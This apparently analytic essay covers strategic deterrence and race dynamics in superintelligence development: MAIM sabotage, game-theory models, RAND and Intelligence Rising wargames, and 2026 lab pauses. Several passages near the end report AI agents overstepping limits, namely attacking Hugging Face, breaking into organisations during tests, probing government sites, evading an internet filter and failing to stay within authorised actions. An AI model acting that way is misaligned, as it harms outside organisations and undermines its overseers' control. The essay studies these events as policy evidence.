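MIRI expects sabotage to slow AI projects without stopping them, as has usually happened in the tabletop exercises it describes. It cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. The worm probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have, though the attack is usually considered a success.

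Hendrycks and Khoja respond that protecting an AI project against all these attacks would take a lot of time and effort, and would make its developer much less competitive. This argument is good for the near future, while most computing power is still in a few large data centres. It will become weaker if developers learn to train advanced models across many smaller sites.

A state may also have to repeat its preventive attacks, as the United States and Israel did in Iran after enriched uranium survived the first bombing. An attack on an AI project might do even less lasting damage, because developers can keep copies of a model in several places and their researchers would still know how to build another.

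### A leader beyond reach

Mazarr and his colleagues also doubt that MAIM would deter a state that expected to reach superintelligence before anyone could attack it, because the state could then use superintelligence to block the attack.

How likely this is depends on how long an intelligence recursion would take. David Abecassis thinks it could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China might not notice in time if American progress were too fast, but that if it were too slow, the United States might never gain a decisive lead and China would have no reason to attack.

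Speed also matters for the escalation ladder. A rival with a year to act could start with a minor cyberattack and wait for a response. With only a few weeks, it might have to skip the mild measures that are supposed to keep the crisis under control. A government that expects to lose its chance to attack also has a reason to act early, while its evidence is still poor.

MIRI would therefore draw the red line much earlier, perhaps at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of large amounts of computing power. These are easier to monitor than a model's abilities, and an early line would leave more time to respond. But it would prevent the development of advanced AI altogether, not just the most dangerous kinds, and would delay some of its benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja say the inspections they want could also support earlier lines if a line drawn at a recursion proved too late.

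### Escalation to nuclear war

A state might not dare to carry out a MAIM attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese missile attack on an American data centre would be even more dangerous. China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. If American leaders expected this, China's threat would not deter them.

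Most people also see training an AI model as a normal business activity and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as governments come to understand what superintelligence could do. In their view, a bid for total dominance would itself be an aggressive act, and sabotaging it would be self-defence. They point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that even if superintelligence would not let any state win a nuclear war, unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis". They also write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Mazarr similarly reports that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual and do not expect to fall decisively behind at any one moment.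 If China's leaders share this view, they have little reason to make the threats on which MAIM depends.

An American breakthrough in AI could lead the closest competitor to speed up its own work and a weaker one to attack. Delaney thinks China might trust itself to catch up quickly, in which case it would not need to attack. Russia cannot otherwise compete in AI, so he thinks it may have more reason to turn to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and suggest that a country in Russia's position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

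Delaney has put rough probabilities on the main steps of the MAIM argument, with the United States in the lead.

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| If both happen, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | About 60% |
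| All three | About 25% |

These are one researcher's judgements, and the second step leaves out the best possible result, in which the threat stops the United States from ever racing and China doesn't have to attack anything. Under Delaney's definition, this would be a failure of MAIM. He recognises, though, that Washington might decide not to race if it expected to back down eventually.

### Why fear of disaster may not slow the race

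Governments might hold back even without threats from rivals, because a superintelligence that nobody could control would ruin their own countries too. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), the finance researcher David Tan uses a comparison with a nuclear standoff to argue that this fear would not slow an AGI race, however terrible the disaster.

In the standoff, a state is considering a first strike. Let p be the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, V the value of succeeding, D the cost of retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of striking. On average, the strike is worth pV − (1 − p)D − I. Waiting is worth about zero, because the enemy also fears retaliation and peace continues. The strike therefore pays only if the prize is greater than:

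V* = (I + (1 − p)D) / p

Suppose p is 0.5 and I is 5. The prize has to be worth more than 110 if the harm from retaliation would be 100, and more than 1,010 if the harm would be 1,000. The greater the harm, the less likely it is that any prize is big enough.

In the AGI race, p is the chance that the system stays under control, D is the cost to each side of a global catastrophe if it does not, and I is the cost of investing in the system. Launching first is again worth pV − (1 − p)D − I. But Tan assumes that if one state waits, its rival will launch, with the same risk of catastrophe. Waiting is therefore worth −(1 − p)D instead of zero. Both choices include the same expected loss from a catastrophe, so it cancels out of the comparison. If the loser gets none of the prize, launching first is better whenever the prize is greater than:

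V* = I / p

With the same numbers, the threshold is 10, whether the catastrophe would cost 100 or 1,000.

| Cost of disaster | Prize needed for a nuclear first strike | Prize needed to launch AGI before a rival | Prize needed for the AGI launch to pay on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 10 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 1,010 | 10 | 1,010 |

Tan calls the range between the last two columns the "suicide region". Suppose the prize is worth 50 and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100. A state that launches first can expect to lose 30, while one that lets its rival launch can expect to lose 50. Each would therefore rather launch, though neither would lose anything if both held off.

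The problem can be even worse if each side trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose a state counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100, and thinks its own system has a 50% chance of staying under control and its rival's has a 45% chance. In Tan's formula for this case, the threshold falls to zero, so the state would rather launch for even the smallest prize than let its rival go first. A greater fear of disaster would then speed up the race. For similar reasons, Tan expects a limited AI accident to have little effect on the race unless governments respond by changing the rewards and penalties.

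### The missing second strike

Tan argues that the two cases differ because whoever reaches AGI first becomes so dominant that the loser cannot retaliate. But the cost of the catastrophe would cancel out even if the winner were less dominant, because both sides suffer it equally. Dominance matters because it removes any cost that would fall on the winner alone.

In his example of restoring such a cost, a developer has to put up money in advance and forfeits it by launching an unsafe system. When the potential loss is 100, the threshold goes back up to 110, the same as in the nuclear case. A believable threat to retaliate against the winner would have a similar effect.

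The loser of an AI race may still have a second strike. Wildeford and Delaney think nuclear powers could probably protect their weapons well enough to retaliate even against a state with superintelligence, and Fearon thinks so too. But a threat to start a nuclear war because a rival had launched an AI system would be hard to believe. The loser's weapons would be more useful for protecting its independence after the race.

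If the loser could keep its independence, it would also keep something of value, and Tan's model allows for this. If the loser gets a share S of the prize, the threshold becomes:

V* = I / ((1 − 2S)p)

With the same numbers, it rises from 10 to 20 if the loser gets a quarter of the prize, and to 100 if the loser gets 45%. With an equal split, nobody has a reason to launch first. Modest sharing would therefore do little, which weakens proposals to calm the race by promising rivals some of the benefits.

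Tan's model does not include sabotage, but suppose we add it and rivals wreck four out of five projects on each side before launch. The threshold rises from 10 to 50 because each launch has a smaller chance of winning the prize, but the threshold still does not depend on how bad a catastrophe would be. In this model, threatening sabotage can slow the race only to the extent that the sabotage works.

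Sabotage that only delays a project could still help. Tan assumes that the longer developers work on safety, the more likely they are to keep control. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 and a delay raised the chance of keeping control from 50% to 80%, the prize needed to make a launch worthwhile on average would fall from 110 to about 31. Far fewer launches would be reckless. But developers under attack might spend the extra time protecting their data centres.

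### Whether states can choose to wait

Tan's result also depends on the assumption that the rival will launch if nobody else does. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, models the choice before the race starts, when both states can still hold back. According to Tan, the paper finds that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from losing control is greater than the advantage of being first. This fits the numbers used above, since with a prize worth 50 and a catastrophe counted as a loss of 100, a state that trusts its rival to wait is better off waiting too.

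Inspections could create some of that trust, but Tan does not think they would be enough. A leader that knew its rival was far behind could slow down, but a state that learned from inspections that its rival was close to launching might rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing. He therefore wants states to combine inspections with an agreement to share the benefits.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, models the race as a series of games between the United States and China. In the simplest game, which they play once, both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but they sabotage each other instead. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and preemptive strikes, and each makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition often helps players cooperate.

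Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model when he adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control. This seems to contradict Tan's view that a shared danger doesn't affect the decision to launch. The most likely explanation is that Root's players, like those of Abraham and colleagues, can choose to cooperate, while Tan's have already started a race that one of them is bound to finish.

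Root's simplest game also shows how MAIM could go wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues want the threat of sabotage to make sabotage unnecessary, but Root's players carry it out. Their economies then grow more slowly than they would have with cooperation, and neither side is safer from the other.

All three models include two rival powers and no allies. They can help explain why one state's progress might make another speed up or attack, but not how a patron might restrain or protect an ally.

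### Whether to protect data centres

Mazarr offers an alternative to MAIM that he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while gathering as much intelligence as possible and investing enough to avoid falling far behind. Above all, they would make their AI systems and their societies harder to damage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down.

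These proposals conflict with MAIM over how to treat data centres. Mazarr would harden, hide and disperse AI infrastructure so that nobody could gain by attacking it. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state that did this while refusing to negotiate would confirm its rivals' worst fears. A government that fortified its data centres to make a crisis less likely could therefore convince its rival that it was preparing to break away.

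Wohlstetter's case for protecting bombers so that they could retaliate does not settle whether data centres should be protected. A protected data centre might also help a state defend itself, but the state might be using it to build a system to disarm its rivals.

Whether protecting data centres is sensible depends largely on how superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to come through many small steps, at different times in different fields, with years of testing and manufacturing before many discoveries have much effect. In that case no single advance would be worth a war, and protecting data centres would be sensible. If AI that improves itself could turn a small lead into total dominance within months, rivals would have good reason to fear a project they could no longer sabotage, and some might attack before its defences were complete.

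Washington could also reject MAIM openly. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States protects and conceals its AI projects and commits to massive retaliation against anyone who attacks them. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. It would bring retaliation back into AI deterrence as a way to protect the state that is trying to win the race.

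## Games about the AI race itself

Tan, Root, and Abraham and colleagues all had to assume what each side in an AI race wants. Other researchers have asked people to play the governments and companies in the race and watched what they chose. These games are about AI, so they can test the two nuclear findings without assuming that AI resembles nuclear weapons.

The longest-running game about the AI race is Intelligence Rising, which a small group of AI researchers designed. RAND has run far more games in its Day After AGI series, on a platform called Infinite Potential. The series borrows its format from exercises that RAND developed in the early 1990s, partly to study nuclear proliferation.

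| Game | Runs | Players | Where play begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43, from September 2020 to July 2024 | Rival teams of governments and AI companies | Before anyone has transformative AI |
| Two Moonshots (RAND) | 6 | One American team | China decides to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months |
| Cyber Surprise (RAND) | 6 | One American team | China has a cyber AI that is ahead of American defences |
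| Robot Insurgency (RAND) | 4 | One American team | A massive cyberattack of unknown origin hits the United States |
| Societal Warfare (RAND) | 7, from June 2025 to April 2026 | One American team | China exploits Americans' anger about AI |

### When rival teams can respond

A cascade needs at least two sides, and Intelligence Rising is the only game in the table that has them. Its teams decide what AI research to pursue and how to deal with each other as the technology improves. Facilitators decide the results of the teams' moves.

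Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), drawing on the experience of facilitators who oversaw the 43 games, describe AI races as destabilising. Teams in second place sometimes attacked. This is the sabotage kind of cascade, since a team with a secure lead would have had much less reason to attack. Players also formed blocs and made international agreements, but some defected. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, as one would expect when a rival can steal a finished model.

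The games did not all follow one path from a breakthrough to a conflict, and an unexpected crisis could dramatically change the course of AI development. Gruetzemacher and colleagues regard international cooperation as crucial to avoiding catastrophe. That lesson depends partly on what the facilitators assume about advanced AI. If they treat it as likely to escape control, games in which teams refuse to cooperate will tend to end in disaster, and players will learn that cooperation is essential. Facilitators who thought it was easy to control could use the same game to teach nearly the opposite.

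The facilitators' experience is good evidence that certain patterns recur, but much weaker evidence of how often a race ends in conflict, because people remember dramatic games better than dull ones. The 43 games also can't be treated as repetitions of one experiment, because the first took place two years before ChatGPT came out, and players in 2024 must have had very different ideas about what AI could do than the first players did.

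The AI Futures Project, a non-profit best known for its AI 2027 forecast, has run similar exercises in which some players act as AI systems. The evidence from them is informal. In one player's account, non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. The attack is close to the upper rungs of the escalation ladder in the MAIM proposal, and the players reached it without a nuclear scenario to copy. But a single account shows only that players will sometimes go that far.

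A reader of that account criticised the game for including too few AI systems. He expected thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals, but the game seemed to have between one and four. This matters for cascades because a game with one AI per side makes the race look like a contest between two or three powers, each fearing a single breakthrough. If many systems were spread among many owners, players might struggle to tell who was ahead or whom to attack.

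RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes another game, Breakwater, which RAND designed to study when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's AI progress. RAND also uses it to study how beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the risks that players accept, and what makes the competition more or less stable. These questions are closer to the cascade finding than anything in the Day After series. However, RAND had only begun to play the game, and offers initial observations and hypotheses instead of firm results.

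### A Chinese programme and an American claim

Two Moonshots is the clearest test so far of how American officials might respond to news of a breakthrough. As in the rest of the series, each run takes two hours and has two turns. The players act as the president's senior national security advisers and recommend what the president should do, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor.

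*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the six runs. In the first turn, American intelligence reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on its $200 billion programme. In the second, a leading American AI company asked for direct government support because it had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed represented AGI.

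The players disagreed about what to do, and their recommendations followed from what they believed about AGI.

| What a player believed | What the player tended to recommend |
|---|---|
| The first to reach AGI gains a lasting advantage | An aggressive response, fast enough to bypass the government's usual procedures |
| Falling behind China is a bigger threat than AI itself | Speeding up American AI or working against China's |
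| The danger to humanity from unsafe AI is the main concern | An understanding with China, even if it costs the United States some of its lead |

More than any other factor, the belief in a lasting advantage determined how seriously players considered steps that would help American AI but could make a crisis with China harder to control. Players' judgment of how much time they had depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought of it as a very good research assistant had less reason to hurry than those who thought it would soon make its owner unbeatable.

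The news started a cascade in the sense that it made some players want to speed up or obstruct China, but others responded by seeking talks. Fear of catastrophe cannot slow the race in Tan's model, but here it moved some players towards cooperation, probably because they had not yet accepted that a launch was inevitable.

The players' beliefs may not have caused their recommendations, since RAND did not assign those beliefs at random. A player who already favoured a hard line against China may have found it easier to believe in a lasting first-mover advantage because that belief justified the policy.

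In the scenario, a rival also never reaches AGI. The Chinese programme was only a plan, and the company that claimed AGI was American. Players debated what would happen if China got there first, but the first turn tests only whether an announced attempt is enough to provoke a response, which it was for some players. Similarly, Israel attacked Iran in 2025 before Iran had a bomb.

Cyber Surprise starts closer to a real threshold crossing, because China already has the system that Americans fear. With only American players, the game can show how Washington might react to that system, but nobody has to decide how Beijing would respond. These games therefore cover only the first reaction in a cascade.

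Even in that first link, the players only recommended action. They did not have to pay for a crash programme or live with the crisis it might cause, so, like the people who answered Reddie and Goldblum's survey on nuclear crises, they may have endorsed drastic steps too readily.

The players spent much of their time considering whether to believe what they had been told. China's twelve-month schedule and the American company's request both implied technical claims that someone would have to check. The players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would bring a durable advantage. Players in the NPEC game about Iran had a similar problem with Israel's photographs, but they agreed on what a bomb was. In Two Moonshots, even a completely honest report could leave players divided over whether anyone had reached AGI.

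### When nobody knows who attacked

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) shows how a response can go wrong before any rival has done anything. In the game, the American government cannot at first tell who is behind a massive cyberattack. About a week of game time later, it learns that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible. The agents are spreading through the world's digital infrastructure and damaging economies and armed forces, and nobody knows their motives.

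Across the four runs, the players' preferred responses depended on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and these responses were incompatible. Retaliating against China for something a rogue AI had done, for instance, would alienate a government whose help the United States might need to shut the AI down. The players therefore wanted to identify the attacker quickly. They thought this would require better tools for analysing AI models, and perhaps partnerships with AI companies, which employ most of the people with the necessary skills.

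Many of them also thought existing capabilities would be inadequate. If the attacker was a rogue AI that had already spread so widely, an effective response might be nearly impossible. Neither deterrence nor a patron's influence would help much, because the attacker would have no government to threaten. RAND published the report in October 2025. The scenario seemed less far-fetched after July 2026, when OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face, though on a vastly smaller scale.

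In the Societal Warfare scenario, China ran an information campaign that played on Americans' worries about AI safety and lost jobs, then physically attacked AI infrastructure. RAND wrote those attacks into the scenario, so they are not evidence that a Chinese government would sabotage American data centres. The players' difficulties in responding are more informative. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports that players struggled to tell protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack apart in time to decide on a response. They also found that ordinary diplomatic, economic and cyber measures might not be enough.

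These results complicate the theory of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja may be right that an anonymous threat can deter an AI project. But a victim that does not know who attacked it may also retaliate against the wrong country, and the risk of a wider war then depends on the victim's guess about who was responsible. Anonymity also protects the saboteur from the victim's patron, which cannot punish an attacker it cannot identify.

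### What allies did

No team in these games restrained or shielded an ally. Intelligence Rising had no teams for allied states, and the players in the Day After games were all American advisers, so allies could appear only in discussion.

In Societal Warfare, players thought that the United States and its allies would respond better if they identified attackers together and coordinated their next steps, but RAND reports that the mechanisms for doing so are still lacking. It recommends joint attribution, export controls and new institutions for collective response. This supports cooperation among allies, but it does not show whether an ally would obey Washington or whether Washington would deter an enemy from attacking that ally.

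*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate set of three exercises, in which senior officials in three allied countries (Germany, the Netherlands and France) acted as cabinet members in a crisis over the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. Each exercise had 15 to 20 officials. Their governments had to rely on what the AI's developer chose to tell them.

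Although the crisis was not part of a race and no one played Washington, the exercises suggest that the condition about what a patron can see may work differently for AI. A patron trying to restrain an ally's weapons programme has to know what the ally is doing, but in these exercises it was the allies who could not find out enough, about a company's product. If that company were American, Washington might be able to influence its allies by deciding what the company could share, without threatening to withdraw anything.

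In the race games, the closest parallel to a patron is a government dealing with its own companies. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising found that players struggled to align corporate and national interests. In Two Moonshots, the American company asked Washington for support, which gave the government a chance to set conditions. Players wanted a framework for working with such companies and discussed measures including capital investment, looser energy regulation, and access to sensitive or even classified data.

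All of these would make the company faster but also more dependent on the government, which could later threaten to withhold them. The games ended too soon to show whether a government would make that threat during a race, when slowing its own leading company would help China. The United States did not have this problem with West Germany, because American security did not depend on a West German bomb.

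### How the results compare with the nuclear games

The losing side behaved similarly in the AI games and the nuclear ones. In Intelligence Rising, second-place teams attacked. In the CSIS and MIT game about Taiwan, Chinese teams faced defeat on the island in 12 of the 15 runs and recommended using nuclear weapons in seven of those 12, according to the game's report, which The Republic of Agora (2024) republished.

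| What the American team did next | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrew | 2 | China kept an enclave on Taiwan |
| Attacked China's nuclear forces | 1 | China kept an enclave on Taiwan |
| Attacked Chinese cities and society | 3 | Global conflagration |
| Used nuclear weapons on Chinese operational targets | 1 | Return to the situation before the war |

The gamble left China with something in three of the seven runs and led to global disaster in another three. A team that already expects to lose may find those odds acceptable. The runner-up in an AI race could reason the same way if it believed the leader's advantage would be permanent, a belief that also made players in Two Moonshots more aggressive. But the Chinese team did not recommend nuclear use in five of the 12 crises, so expecting defeat does not make a drastic step inevitable.

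The games differ more in what sets off the response. In the INSS game, Iran's test was a single event that everyone knew had happened. In the AI games, players reacted to a lead, a spending plan or a company's claim. A cascade could therefore start earlier in an AI race than in a nuclear one, and could start by mistake. It could also fail to start if officials were still arguing about one claim when the next arrived.

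Players in the two sets of games also had different reasons for restraint. At Herzliya and in the Saban Center's game, Israel held back largely because the United States told it to. In Two Moonshots, the players who wanted to hold back did so because they feared the technology.

### Who organises the games and what they are for

RAND designed the Day After series to help governments prepare, not to predict events. Rich Girven of RAND writes that the series should identify the decisions, capabilities and plans that a government might need. RAND's researchers asked players what they wanted to know and what they wished they had. Those questions will almost always produce a list of things the government should build. They are less suited to finding out whether a rival's breakthrough changes what players do. To test that, some groups would have to play without the breakthrough.

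The size of the series can also mislead, because many of the simulations have little to do with a race between states. Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play in about a year, and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) covers 26 games about economic disruption, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises about AI and biological threats, with 119 participants. The Two Moonshots, Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency scenarios account for 16 runs between them.

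Smith and colleagues say that RAND plans to look for trends once it has enough runs of a single scenario. Until then, the six runs of Two Moonshots are best read as six conversations among informed people. RAND chose players for their careers and knowledge, and sought a broad range because nobody has experienced an AGI crisis. It asked for only light role-play, so players represented their department's interests without imitating any real official. This let them speak more freely than a serving Secretary of Defense could, and probably made them more open to an understanding with China than a cabinet under political pressure would be.

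The facilitator has a lot of influence in such a short game. In the Day After series, the facilitator also plays the National Security Advisor. Players will probably discuss speeding up more if the facilitator keeps returning to the threat from China, and discuss negotiations more if the facilitator dwells on the loss of control. Facilitators have even more influence in Intelligence Rising, because they also decide how events turn out.

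Many of the organisers and their supporters were worried about advanced AI before the games began. Avin has worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The donors behind the RAND centre include Open Philanthropy, Founders Pledge, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, all of whom have paid for work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings, and there is no sign that they dictated any. The influence is more likely to come through the choice of scenarios. Every scenario in the table assumes that AI will soon be powerful enough to cause a national crisis, and players who doubt this cannot act on their doubt.

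## How rivals have responded to AI milestones so far

In 2026, AI developers and governments faced real milestones like those wargame designers had invented. New models became much better at hacking, AI agents broke into a real company's systems, and OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their work. These events are the most direct evidence on whether one developer's progress changes what its rivals do. But each happened only once, and companies and governments made most of the important decisions in private.

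| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic | Drops its commitment to pause if its safeguards fall behind |
| April | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview is the first model to finish a British test of network attacks |
| By May | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 finishes the same test |
| May | United States and China | Agree to start official talks on AI |
| August | OpenAI and Anthropic | Each pauses some of its training |
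| 1 September | OpenAI | Names GPT-6 Astra its first model at its Critical level for cyber capability |
| 12 September | Anthropic | Its chief executive calls for the industry to control its pace |
| 25 September | United States and China | Announce an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |
| Late September | OpenAI | Pauses more work and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 16 November | United States | Restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips |
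| 19 November | United States and China | Reportedly agree to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI |

### Why rivals catch up so quickly

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether advanced models can attack a simulated computer network from start to finish. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in April, and GPT-5.5 had done so by May. This looks like a cascade, since one company crossed a threshold and its main rival followed within weeks.

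OpenAI may have reacted to Anthropic's result, but the two companies were already racing, so OpenAI might have reached this level in the spring anyway. They also use similar methods and chips and much of the same published research, so they might have reached it at about the same time even without a rivalry.

A reaction to a rival cannot explain much of GPT-5.5's ability. Developers take months to plan and train a leading model, so OpenAI must have done most of the work before April. It could still have reacted by releasing the model or sending it to outside testers sooner. Similarly, India's tests of May 1998 prompted Pakistan to test a bomb it had already developed.

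The effect of the existing race is harder to separate from that of shared techniques, and the two have different consequences for policy. An agreement among the leading companies could slow the whole field if rivalry sets the pace. If the pace depends on shared techniques instead, others would overtake any company that stopped, and limits on chips or published research would be more effective. Keeping a breakthrough secret would slow rivals mainly if they were reacting to news of it.

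| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Response to the crossing | Budgets, staffing or release dates change soon after the news, and rivals take longer to match breakthroughs that a developer keeps secret |
| A race already under way | Earlier plans aim to beat a rival to the same level, and developers slow down when their rivals do |
| Shared techniques | Developers with no rival to beat catch up just as fast, while those without the methods or chips fall behind |

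The best evidence of how rivals respond would be dated internal records, which outsiders rarely see. If milestones make rivals speed up, public data should show the best models improving faster some months after each one, once developers have had time to train new systems. By the end of 2026, too little time had passed since Mythos Preview to test this well.

### A commitment that depended on competitors

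Before any of these models appeared, Anthropic changed its policy on pausing development, and the change is the best-documented case of a developer's restraint depending on its rivals. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what Anthropic will do as its models become more dangerous. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, earlier versions required the company to pause training of more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

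Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The version that took effect on 8 July still has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, Anthropic argued that if it slowed down to put safeguards in place while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead, leaving it less able to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic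 had promised to pause whatever its rivals did, and that the company was responsible for this. Version 3.0 made the condition clearer.

A rule of pausing only with a significant lead restrains developers least when the race is closest. If two developers both adopt the rule and are close together, neither pauses. If one pulls ahead, it may pause, but it has a reason to start again as soon as the other closes the gap.

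Under this rule, a rival's breakthrough can also start a cascade without making anyone speed up. A company that would have stopped keeps going, but outsiders see only that it has released another model. Historians of nuclear weapons would have the same difficulty if every country had a weapons programme and they had to work out which countries would otherwise have ended theirs.

Anthropic's reasons, as GovAI describes them, concern competitors in general and do not show that any particular breakthrough led the company to change its position. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in not having to pause, which makes its stated reasons weaker evidence of what drove the decision.

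GovAI also mentions that under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher capability threshold could force the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work, which gave it an incentive not to declare. This affects how to read the whole sequence, because the date when a developer declares a crossing, as OpenAI did for Astra, depends partly on the consequences of declaring it.

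### What made companies pause

OpenAI held back several times in August and September because of what its own systems had done or might do. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, would reach Critical, the highest level in its policy on dangerous capabilities. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

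On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks some of the reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for release. In this kind of training, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at the Critical level, and on 3 September it began giving selected customers access.

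Anthropic, too, paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks that summer, as it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Each company's own security incidents were enough to explain its pause, so restraint need not have spread from one to the other. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and at the end of that month Anthropic had revealed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

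On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the general aim and promised to match that commitment, while Elon Musk, who founded xAI, wrote "Dario is right".

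Altman's promise is the clearest response to a rival in this sequence, because he said which of Anthropic's steps OpenAI would match. It shows that developers can follow each other towards caution as well as danger. But having evaluators does not by itself slow a company down, and neither company promised to slow down alone. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg indicated that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

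In another OpenAI incident, on 20 September, an agent in a training run got around an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. Press Trust of India reported that by 25 September the company had said it would also pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

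A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI's rivals did not visibly pause when it did. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with restricted access at first. Both companies must have planned these launches well before OpenAI announced its pause, so they are little evidence of how rivals respond to a pause. Whether they delayed later models would be better evidence.

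These pauses still count against the view that no company in a close race will ever slow down. OpenAI shelved a flagship model while strong competitors were releasing theirs. A danger that a company has seen in its own systems seems to have influenced it more than warnings about the race in general. The danger was that OpenAI's own agents could harm other organisations and OpenAI would get the blame, unlike the shared catastrophe in Tan's model.

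Public warnings continued into November. Alexandr Wang, who helped write the MAIM proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on the danger of losing control of superintelligence. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he wrote that researchers would have to depart from the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, but neither she nor Wang could make other companies stop.

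### How Washington has tried to stay ahead

President Trump refused to slow American development. In late September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. He told the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, VOA reports, though he also said people had to watch the technology and be careful with it. After meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping on the same trip, he said both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. These remarks are hard to reconcile, but none commits the United States to waiting for anyone.

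His administration instead tried to slow China. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened controls on advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres whose computing power Chinese companies can rent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

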